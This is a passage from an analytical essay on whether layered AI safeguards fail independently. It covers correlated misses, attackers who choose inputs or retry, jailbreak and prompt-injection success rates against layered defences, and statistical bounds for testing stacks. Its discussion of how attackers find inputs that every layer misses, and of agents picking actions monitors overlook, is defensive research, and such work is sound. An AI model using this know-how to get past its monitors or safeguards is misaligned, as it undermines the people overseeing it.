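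Yang measures an action's difficulty for two judges by how many of the other layers miss it. If the other layers are also judges, any weakness common to all judges counts as difficulty, and difficulty accounts for 54% of the excess joint misses. Adding the rule layer to the measure, with the same actions and judges' verdicts, lowers this share to 32%, because the rules' mistakes are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges. Both figures count referrals as stops.

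Yang also tested whether judges miss the same actions because disguised commands fool several of them at once. Two judges were less likely to miss the same action if it contained encoded or indirect commands, perhaps because the disguise looked suspicious. This makes disguised commands a less likely explanation for shared misses but leaves open others, such as similar training data. The test also relied on at most three joint misses per pair of judges.

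In the earlier version of the chatbot study, the two probes seemed to be a clear case of a shared mechanism, because their failures had an odds ratio of 159 among equally hard requests. The ratio fell to 12 when the researchers used the majority of five grader verdicts instead of one. With the new cut-offs they could not calculate it, and they withdrew the claim.

Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest a better test, which would change only the suspected mechanism. If safeguards fail together because they all depend on the same model, strengthening that model's refusal training should lower the correlation between them. Their results on two models don't provide this test. The average φ was 0.585 on Vicuna and 0.285 on the more cautious Llama-2, but φ between two attacks with no safeguards fell in about the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.30, so the difference between the models is enough to explain the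 drop.

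## What changes when an attacker chooses the inputs?

The theorems compare probabilities under one fixed distribution of requests, but an attacker chooses the distribution. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of ordinary harmful requests, and 0.5% get past both. If the layers failed independently, 1% would get past both, so φ is −0.06 and the pair looks better than independent. But an attacker who can find requests in that 0.5% and sends only those will get past both layers every time.

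The correlation between the same two layers depends on who is sending the requests:

| Source of the harmful requests | Each layer misses | Both miss | Product rule | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | −0.06 |
| 90% ordinary users, 10% the attacker | 19% | 10.5% | 3.6% | 0.44 |
| The attacker | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |

The product rule is exact in the last row only because both layers always fail there, which leaves no variation in their results to correlate.

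The earlier proof that misses are associated assumed that no layer gets stronger as a feature increases, and that the features are independent or associated. The first assumption doesn't depend on who sends the requests, but an attacker can choose which features occur together and so can satisfy or break the second. If the attacker adds each of several tricks at random, independently of the others, the misses remain associated, although every layer's miss rate goes up. If each request contains exactly one trick, and each trick defeats a different layer, the misses are negatively associated.

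An attacker who sends only a single request also removes the covariance term from the Littlewood–Miller equation, because that term comes from averaging over requests. If the layers err independently on request x, both miss it with probability θ₁(x)θ₂(x), and the attacker wants the x that makes this product largest. In the hard-request example, sending only hard requests raises the joint miss rate from 6.4% to 64%. In the example with English and Chinese requests, 0.19% of requests get past both layers in either language, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the language. Against either layer alone, choosing the language it handles worse would give a 19% success rate. Diverse layers can therefore still help against an attacker who chooses the inputs, if each layer is strong where the other is weak.

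### Redundancy against deliberate attacks

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) examined how far models of software diversity apply to security. They defended the use of probabilities against some security engineers' objection that attacks are deliberate rather than random. They argued that deliberate attacks still involve uncertainty, because the attacker is unsure of the system's weaknesses and the owner is unsure what the attacker will try next. For one-off events, a probability expresses strength of belief rather than a long-run frequency.

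Their main example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which are meant to keep the service running as long as one of them works. Physically attacking all 13 takes close to 13 times the effort of attacking one, and so does guessing a separate password for each. But if all the servers share a software flaw that lets an intruder in, breaking into 13 takes little more effort than breaking into one, so the redundancy is nearly useless against that attack.

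Littlewood and Strigini also applied the covariance equation to pairs of intrusion detectors, which watch a network for attacks. They recommended measuring each detector separately on each type of attack. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of attacks, and the detectors miss shares aᵢ and bᵢ of that type, then

P(both miss) ≤ Σ wᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ),

however the detectors depend on each other within a type. But the mix of attacks is, in their words, "under the control of attackers". An attacker who can use any type will put all the weight on the worst one, which leaves only the largest min(aᵢ, bᵢ) as a guarantee.

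The probe and the Gemini classifier described in the previous section both miss at most 9.6% of requests when five types of request are equally common, and 2.7% if they err independently within each type. If the attacker sends only requests that an AI model has disguised, these figures rise to 20.7% and 8.8%.

Once intruders find a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so Littlewood and Strigini separate the time to the first successful intrusion from the intrusions that follow. A joint miss rate averaged over the periods before and after that first intrusion would not describe either period accurately.

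### Trying again

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, then

P(at least one of k tries succeeds) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

A stack that misses 1% of tries gives way with probability 63% within 100 tries and 95% within 300.

Tries at the same request are rarely independent, because a request that is hard to stop in one wording is often hard to stop in another. Let Q be the success rate per try for a randomly chosen request. The probability of at least one success in k tries is then 1 − E[(1 − Q)ᵏ], which is at most 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, the probability for independent tries with q = E[Q]. The same inequality applied to false alarms. So although association between layers helps an attacker, an attacker who needs an answer to a particular request is less likely to get it when tries are associated.

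In the hard-request example, at least one of ten independent tries would get past both layers 49% of the time. If rewording a request changes how each layer reads it but not its difficulty, ten tries at one request succeed only 10% of the time, because nearly all the successes come from the tenth of requests that are hard. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can get back to 49% by picking a new request at random for each try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.

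Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attacks on several chatbots with 159 harmful prompts. For any one prompt, the chance that every try fails falls exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over prompts, it usually falls more slowly, as a power law, because prompts differ in difficulty and a few very resistant ones account for most of the remaining failures.

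Feng and colleagues describe the spread of Q with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have resisted k tries is then roughly proportional to k^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very resistant. If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many tries. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The average error was 12.0 points for a simpler method that treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. They warn that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

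One test measured how often prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, as the number of attempts grew. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Assuming independence would therefore overstate the danger of repeated attempts here, but relying on the single-attempt rate would understate it by much more.

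### Ten tries at a layered defence

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested layered defences against repeated attempts. They protected two small open models with two input defences. Spotlighting puts the user's message between markers, with an instruction to treat it as data. A self-reminder adds an instruction after the message to decline harmful requests. The layered defence combines both with a check on the response, in which the same model rereads its answer outside the conversation and withholds it if it seems harmful.

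The tests used 300 harmful requests, first with one fixed prompt each and then with an attacking AI model that was allowed up to ten tries. The last column shows the success rate expected from ten independent tries if each were as likely to succeed as the fixed prompt.

| Model and defence | Fixed prompt | Up to ten tries | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
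| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 93% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 90% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 57% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 52% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

The attacker gained mostly from having more tries, rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, it succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it couldn't, compared with 11 for the fixed prompts. The fixed prompts also gave a misleading comparison of defences. On Llama they showed no real difference between the self-reminder and spotlighting, but when the attacker had ten tries, spotlighting let through almost twice as many attacks as the self-reminder did.

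Adding a second input defence to the first helped little. On Qwen, adding the self-reminder to spotlighting lowered the success rate of fixed prompts from 20.3% to 18.3%, and adding the response check then lowered it to 9.7%. On Llama, the rates were 7.0%, 6.0% and 4.0%. Used alone on Qwen, the self-reminder reduced the number of successful attacks by 31%. If it had done the same to the attacks that got past spotlighting, the success rate would have been 14% rather than 18.3%, though with 300 requests some of that gap could be chance.

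Bayoumi and colleagues explain that both input defences depend on the model obeying an added instruction, while the check does not. That is plausible, but they did not test the check alone, so it may just be the stronger layer. They also report that, with ten tries on Qwen, 73% of the requests that succeeded against spotlighting also succeeded against the self-reminder. Independence would give 60%, so φ is about 0.3. But when they repeated the attack with a new random seed, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which implies a φ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between two runs against the same defence. As in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the overlap between separate attacks is not evidence of a weakness specific to the pair.

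The layered defence also refused more harmless requests. On 250 harmless prompts written to look harmful, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The response check caused only 16 of Qwen's 49 false refusals and 4 of Llama's 64, so a developer might keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals by dropping one of the input defences.

### Is correlation beside the point?

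An intelligent adversary can search for inputs on which all the layers fail, even if such inputs almost never occur by chance. No φ measured on ordinary traffic therefore limits what a successful search can achieve. Correlations between safeguards still matter for security, because the overlap between layers affects how much effort the search takes.

If an attacker draws prompts at random until one works, the number of tries needed is, on average, 1 divided by the joint miss rate for those prompts. That is 10 tries for one layer that misses 10%, 100 for two such layers if they are independent, and only 27 if their φ is 0.3. In the opening example, where φ is −0.06, it is 200. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks and concludes that a few more independent layers can offset an enormous increase in independent attacks.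 Each extra independent layer with a 10% miss rate offsets about a tenfold increase.

This advantage shrinks if the attacker can learn. Lohn also considers an attacker who, after beating a layer once, can always beat it again. The effort needed for each layer then adds up instead of multiplying. Getting past n layers that each miss a share p of attacks takes about n(1 − p)/p failed tries, which is 18 for two layers that each miss 10% and 27 for three, rather than roughly 100 and 1,000. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* notes that staged attacks have defeated layered pipelines in practice.

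Lohn's calculation assumes that an attacker can combine the techniques that beat each layer without one undermining another. But scrambling text might evade a classifier and trigger a filter, or disguising a request might spoil the answer. When techniques conflict like this, the layers together can leave far fewer workable inputs than any one of them leaves alone.

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, with heavily overlapping misses, are easier to evade than a single layer that misses 0.1%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that evading several unrelated detectors at once is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives a more precise condition, in which a search by small changes gets stuck because every change that helps against the main classifier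 would set off a monitor. But its data for up to three monitors level off instead of growing steadily, and it leaves open whether an attacker's effort grows with the number of monitors. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks on assembled stacks, no pair of layers did better than its stronger member, so there is little evidence yet that layering much reduces the set of inputs that work for an attacker in practice.

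Failed tries can also expose the attacker. If each carries a 5% risk of detection, an attacker who needs 27 of them goes unnoticed only a quarter of the time. That would deter one person, but if a hundred such attackers tried, at least one would almost certainly get through. In Lohn's model, holding off 100,000 attackers takes about 15 layers that each require around 20 tries, which leaves just under a 5% chance of at least one breach.

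The effort needed to break real systems varies widely. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for Grok 4.5 and estimates more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no such jailbreak. FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, but its test does not separate the effect of layering from the quality of each layer. It also calls the figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. The UK government's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the resulting jailbreak can be reused, an attacker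 needs to make this effort only once.

Many failures occur without anyone searching for inputs that the safeguards miss. An AI agent may delete the wrong database because it misread an instruction, and some people who ask for harmful help never reword their requests to get past a filter. The layers don't influence which of these cases arise, so a joint miss rate measured on a representative sample is a fair guide to future failures, and the theorems apply whenever their conditions hold. Neither would remain a reliable guide if the agent began choosing actions that its monitors were likely to miss.

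## What can be claimed for a stack without assuming independence?

A developer who doesn't assume independence can still claim a low joint miss rate, but needs other evidence for it. The simplest way to get that evidence is to run the complete stack on harmful requests and count how many get through. Other methods need less joint testing, but they either give weaker guarantees or require stronger assumptions about the layers.

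### Testing the assembled stack

Suppose a stack stops all n harmful requests in a test. If its joint miss rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 harmful requests with no joint miss to claim a joint miss rate of at most 0.1%. Showing that a single layer misses at most 10% takes only about 30 requests with no miss, so a developer may be tempted to test three layers separately and multiply their bounds to get 0.1%, which assumes the layers fail independently.

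The table shows roughly how many requests a test needs, depending on how many joint misses occur in it.

| Claimed joint miss rate | No joint misses | One joint miss | Two joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| At most 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| At most 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

A stack's true joint miss rate must be well below the claimed rate for the stack to have a good chance of passing. A stack with a true rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance.

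The team must also fix the number of requests in advance. If it watches the results and stops when they look good, it will approve bad stacks too often. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a test that allows stopping at any time. Its score starts at 1, rises slightly with each success and falls with each failure. The steps are chosen so that, if the system is no better than the claimed limit, the score's expected value never grows and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For a limit of 0.1%, the score could rise by 0.05% with each request the stack stops and halve with each joint miss. The score would reach 20, and the stack would pass, after about 6,000 requests without a miss. Each miss would add about 1,400 requests.

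None of this makes the result valid for other requests. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider testing a feasible way to support failure rates down to about one in 10,000, provided the test draws its cases with the same probabilities as real operation and judges each result correctly. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests are closer to 30 cases than to 3,000, and a sample of ordinary misuse provides little evidence about an attacker who searches for joint misses.

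The result also applies only to the versions tested. An older Claude model answered some of the batches that Yang had meant for Opus 5. In 36 of the 112 batches, the change was visible only in the log of which model answered each call.

Testing each layer only on what the earlier ones missed can save some work. The miss rates can then be multiplied without assuming independence, as in the guarantees of Bensalem and colleagues. Suppose layer 1 misses 10% of harmful requests. To show that the next layer misses at most 1% of those, a developer needs about 300 of them, which takes about 3,000 harmful requests to find. The expensive later layer, perhaps a human reviewer, has to judge only the 300.

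Measuring the dependence instead of the joint failure rate doesn't help much either. In *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012) judge that estimating the covariance from tests seems as hard as estimating the whole system's failure rate.

### Bounding the joint rate from partial tests

A developer may have tested the layers in pairs but never all together, perhaps because the layers belong to different companies. Bhardwaj and colleagues derive a guarantee from such data without assuming anything about how the parts of a system depend on one another. Their guarantee is a lower bound on the chance that every part works. The same method also gives the bound needed for a stack, which is an upper bound on the chance that every layer misses.

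Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and every pair misses 3.7% together, so φ is 0.3. Each request produces one of eight possible lists of results, from 000 to 111, and the probabilities of these lists are the unknowns. They must add up to 1 and match the three single rates and the three pair rates. These seven equations leave one unknown, the share t that all three layers miss:

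- Each pair misses a request that the third layer stops with probability 3.7% − t.
- Each layer is the only one to miss with probability 2.6% + t.
- No layer misses with probability 81.1% − t.

No probability can be negative, so t lies between 0% and 3.7%. The developer can claim a joint miss rate of at most 3.7%, compared with 10% from the single rates alone. With more layers, a computer can use linear programming to find the largest t that satisfies all the equations and inequalities.

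Real tests only estimate the rates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each rate with a confidence interval and search over every distribution that fits inside all the intervals. The six intervals share a total error probability of 5%, so each needs a confidence level of about 99.2%. If each pair missed 37 of 1,000 requests, the upper end of its interval would be about 5.6%, which becomes the guaranteed limit on t. Running all three layers on the same 1,000 requests and finding none that all three missed would give a limit of 0.3%.

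For three layers that rarely miss, the upper limit on the rate at which all three miss is the lowest rate at which both layers in a pair miss. The remaining layer does not lower this limit, because everything that pair misses might get past it too. Only data on all three layers together can rule this out.

Additional joint measurements never widen the range of possible results, because they can only rule out distributions that fitted before. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 717 missions handled by four agents. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Based only on the success rates for single agents and pairs, that figure could have been anywhere between 50.8% and 55.7%. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%. The lower bound they could guarantee with 95% confidence rose from 24.6% to 41.2%. Counting the missions on which all four succeeded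 would have guaranteed about 50%, so the method is useful mainly when nobody has run the complete system.

The guarantee can get worse if each new measurement takes a share of the 5% error probability, because this widens all the intervals. Dividing the 5% in advance among all the rates one might use avoids this problem. In this example, doing so lowered the first guarantee by only one percentage point.

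### Why a fitted model can become confidently wrong

A statistician might instead fit a model of the dependence, which gives a single estimate rather than a range. A common model assumes that one hidden, normally distributed factor affects every part, much as difficulty does in the earlier sections. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that more data can make the resulting guarantee less reliable.

Their example has three parts that each work 60% of the time, and each pair works together 46.5% of the time. The fitted model gives a 39.2% chance that all three work, but the same single and pair rates also fit a distribution in which that chance is 33.0%. No analysis of single and pair rates can distinguish the two. If the second distribution is the true one, the model's estimate is about six percentage points too high. A larger sample shrinks the margin for sampling error but not this gap, so eventually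 the whole confidence interval lies above the true value.

In simulations from the 33.0% distribution, the model's 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of 200 runs with 250 missions each, and in 1% of runs with 2,000 missions. When the data came from the fitted model, the bound was correct in 94% to 96% of runs. The linear program's bound was correct in every run of both kinds.

For a stack, the danger is at the upper end of the range. If 60% and 46.5% were miss rates, all three layers could miss together up to 46.5% of the time, while the model's estimate would be 39.2%. Chen's 67 language models, discussed earlier, are a real example of such an underestimate. A model fitted to pairs predicted less than half of the failures that all 67 shared.

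### A layer that may be perfect

Another informal shortcut is to assume pessimistic failure rates for each layer and multiply them. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, discusses this practice for systems with two redundant channels ("pfd" means probability of failure on demand). Their alternative uses the assessor's probability that the channels fail together no more often than they would if their failures were independent.

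A developer who multiplies miss rates may have to overstate them greatly to allow for correlation. If two layers each miss 0.1% of requests and their misses have a correlation of φ = 0.3, both layers miss about 0.03% of requests. To get that figure by multiplication, the developer would have to assume that each layer misses 1.7%, which is 17 times its true rate.

Littlewood and Rushby found a product of probabilities that needs no such adjustment. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail in a way that matters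 for safety, however long it runs.

Let layer A miss a share a of harmful requests, and let b be the probability that layer B is imperfect. Both layers can miss the same request only if A misses it and B is imperfect, so

P(both miss) ≤ P(A misses and B is imperfect) = a × b.

The equality holds because B's imperfection is a property of its design and doesn't vary between requests. Once we know a and b, a miss by A on one request doesn't change the probability that B has any flaw.

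The bound holds even when failures are correlated, because it already assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. If A misses 10% of the requests in some class, and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect for that class, the joint miss rate is at most 0.1% on average. The developer would see one of two outcomes, with a 99% chance that the stack misses nothing in the class and a 1% chance that it misses up to 10%.

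### Where uncertainty brings dependence back

In practice nobody knows a or b exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them can be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so doubt B as well. As with any shared uncertainty, the expected value of ab is then greater than the product of the expected values of a and b.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some fault affects both channels. They assume such a fault always makes the whole system fail, which gives a bound of roughly C + a × b, where a and b are now the assessor's estimates. In their worked example, A fails once in 1,000 demands, B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is one in 100,000. The bound is two in 100,000, twice the product of a and b. If a and b were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but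 the bound would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

The method in the 2012 paper by Littlewood and Povyakalo does not require an estimate of C, but the bound it gives is weak. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below one in 100,000, and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1%. If the assessor says nothing about how these beliefs are related, the expected failure rate could be as high as 5%. The bound is usually close to the smaller of the assessor's two doubts, which are both 5% here.

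A statement of confidence works better. Littlewood and Rushby describe the rule for combining such statements as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that a is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that b is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

Even a perfect monitor is useless if its alarms have no effect. In 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The fuel system had two control computers and used whichever seemed healthier, but the one it selected could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device also monitored the fuel, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace these failures to one mistaken idea of what made a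 control computer healthy, and suggest that monitors should check safety properties of the whole system.

### Which AI safeguards could be perfect?

A classifier for harmful text is a poor candidate for a claim of perfection, because nobody can state exactly what it should stop. Being simple and deterministic isn't enough to support the claim either. Yang's rule layer missed 13% of dangerous actions, and according to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure in testing invalidates the claim.

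A narrower layer could qualify, such as an access control that makes it impossible for an agent to delete a particular database, whatever the agent or its other monitors decide. The control has to act before the deletion. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a safeguard applied only to an action's result can withhold the result but cannot undo the action.

*SAGE* (2026), which proposes a set of safeguards for generative AI, uses a similar idea. It proves that a faulty classifier or monitor cannot grant itself access to protected functions, assuming the design contains no route to that access. Engineers have to justify this assumption for the real system as well as for the simplified model in which they check it.

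Such a layer covers only its own class of failures. The access control does not stop an agent from providing a poison recipe, and an agent that cannot delete the database might still corrupt its contents. The product a × b therefore applies to the deletion of that database but not to harmful behaviour in general.

### One strong layer or several different ones?

For the remaining requests, a developer can look for layers that are likely to fail differently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For example, a cooling failure in a detector may show up in the coolant's flow, pressure or temperature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes that safeguards for AI agents differ in mechanism,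 underlying model and the organisation responsible.

In Yang's experiment, a layer with a different mechanism helped more than one from a different vendor, but only where it was also competent. On one collection of actions, pairing rules with a judge missed significantly fewer dangerous actions than pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons. On the infrastructure actions, which the rules did not target, this held in only 1 of 12. (Both counts treat a referral to a human as a miss.) Yang therefore recommends choosing candidates by mechanism and then measuring the assembled stack.

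The effort of adding a layer could instead go into improving an existing one. If a layer misses 10% of requests, adding a second layer that also misses 10%, with a correlation of φ = 0.3 between their failures, lowers the joint miss rate to 3.7%. Improving the first layer is better if the same effort would bring its miss rate below 3.7%. Multiplying the miss rates, which assumes independence, would put that threshold at 1% and so bias the choice towards adding layers.

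OscarD gives further reasons to prefer one strong layer. A capable attacker may get through any number of weak ones with little extra effort, and a system with fewer parts is easier to reason about. But the first improvements to a new layer are often cheaper than further improvements to an old one, and different layers can draw on different people's skills. Commenting on the essay, zeshen objects that safety engineers don't treat this as a trade-off. They add barriers because even a very good one can fail, not as an excuse for weak ones. That is sound advice, but as OscarD answers, people with a limited budget still have to choose between adding layers and strengthening the ones they have.

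Dung and Mai reject reliance on a single safety technique because no known technique is dependable enough. A second layer also protects against errors in the safety analysis of the first. Suppose a developer believes that one layer misses 0.1% of requests, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and the layer really misses 10%. The expected miss rate is then about 0.6%, mostly because the analysis may be wrong. Adding a second layer that stopped half of the requests the first one missed would help more than cutting the 0.1% to zero.

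A layer's effect on safety is separate from its effect on confidence in the safety assessment. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare a simple, thoroughly verified guard with a second version of the main system built by another team. They conclude that the guard can increase both safety and confidence in the assessment. The second version probably improves safety a good deal but adds less confidence, because its benefit in any particular system is hard to measure. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is often not the case for harmful text.

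### What do safety cases and standards ask for?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) notes that regulators already require safety cases for aircraft and medical devices, and suggests them for general-purpose AI. It warns that a safety case may cover only some of the risks, and suggests reading it alongside an opposing case from outside experts.

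*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause serious harm if it had no safeguards. The paper uses the results of safeguard evaluations to estimate risk and argue that the expected harm stays below a set threshold. Such an argument need not assume independence if the evaluators attack the complete set of safeguards, but if it combines separate tests of each layer, it also needs evidence about how often the layers miss the same attacks.

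Older industries have explicit rules about shared failures. According to Littlewood and Rushby, UK guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends that assessors never claim a probability of common-cause failure below one in 100,000, however good the evidence seems. Under aviation rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. IEC 61508, discussed earlier, requires engineers to estimate β. Both IEC 61508 and the nuclear limit restrict the credit designers can take for redundancy, without requiring them to prove independence.

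None of the company or national AI frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby had examined by late 2024 mentioned diversity or defence in depth, although one research proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI partly addressed these ideas. Their review predates the AI laws and frameworks of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot show whether any of those now requires evidence about joint failures.

Layering has spread since then. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan appeals to defence in depth by name, and the definition quoted earlier from the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes independence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites practical guidance that recommends stacking defences on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated.

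Some recent proposals are more careful. *SAGE* calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact" and says developers must measure the probability of a shared failure. Yang suggests two reporting rules that any framework could easily adopt. First, an evaluation of a stack should state which verdicts count as a stop and, if a layer refers many cases to humans, give results with and without those referrals counted as stops. Second, it should record which version of each model answered every call.
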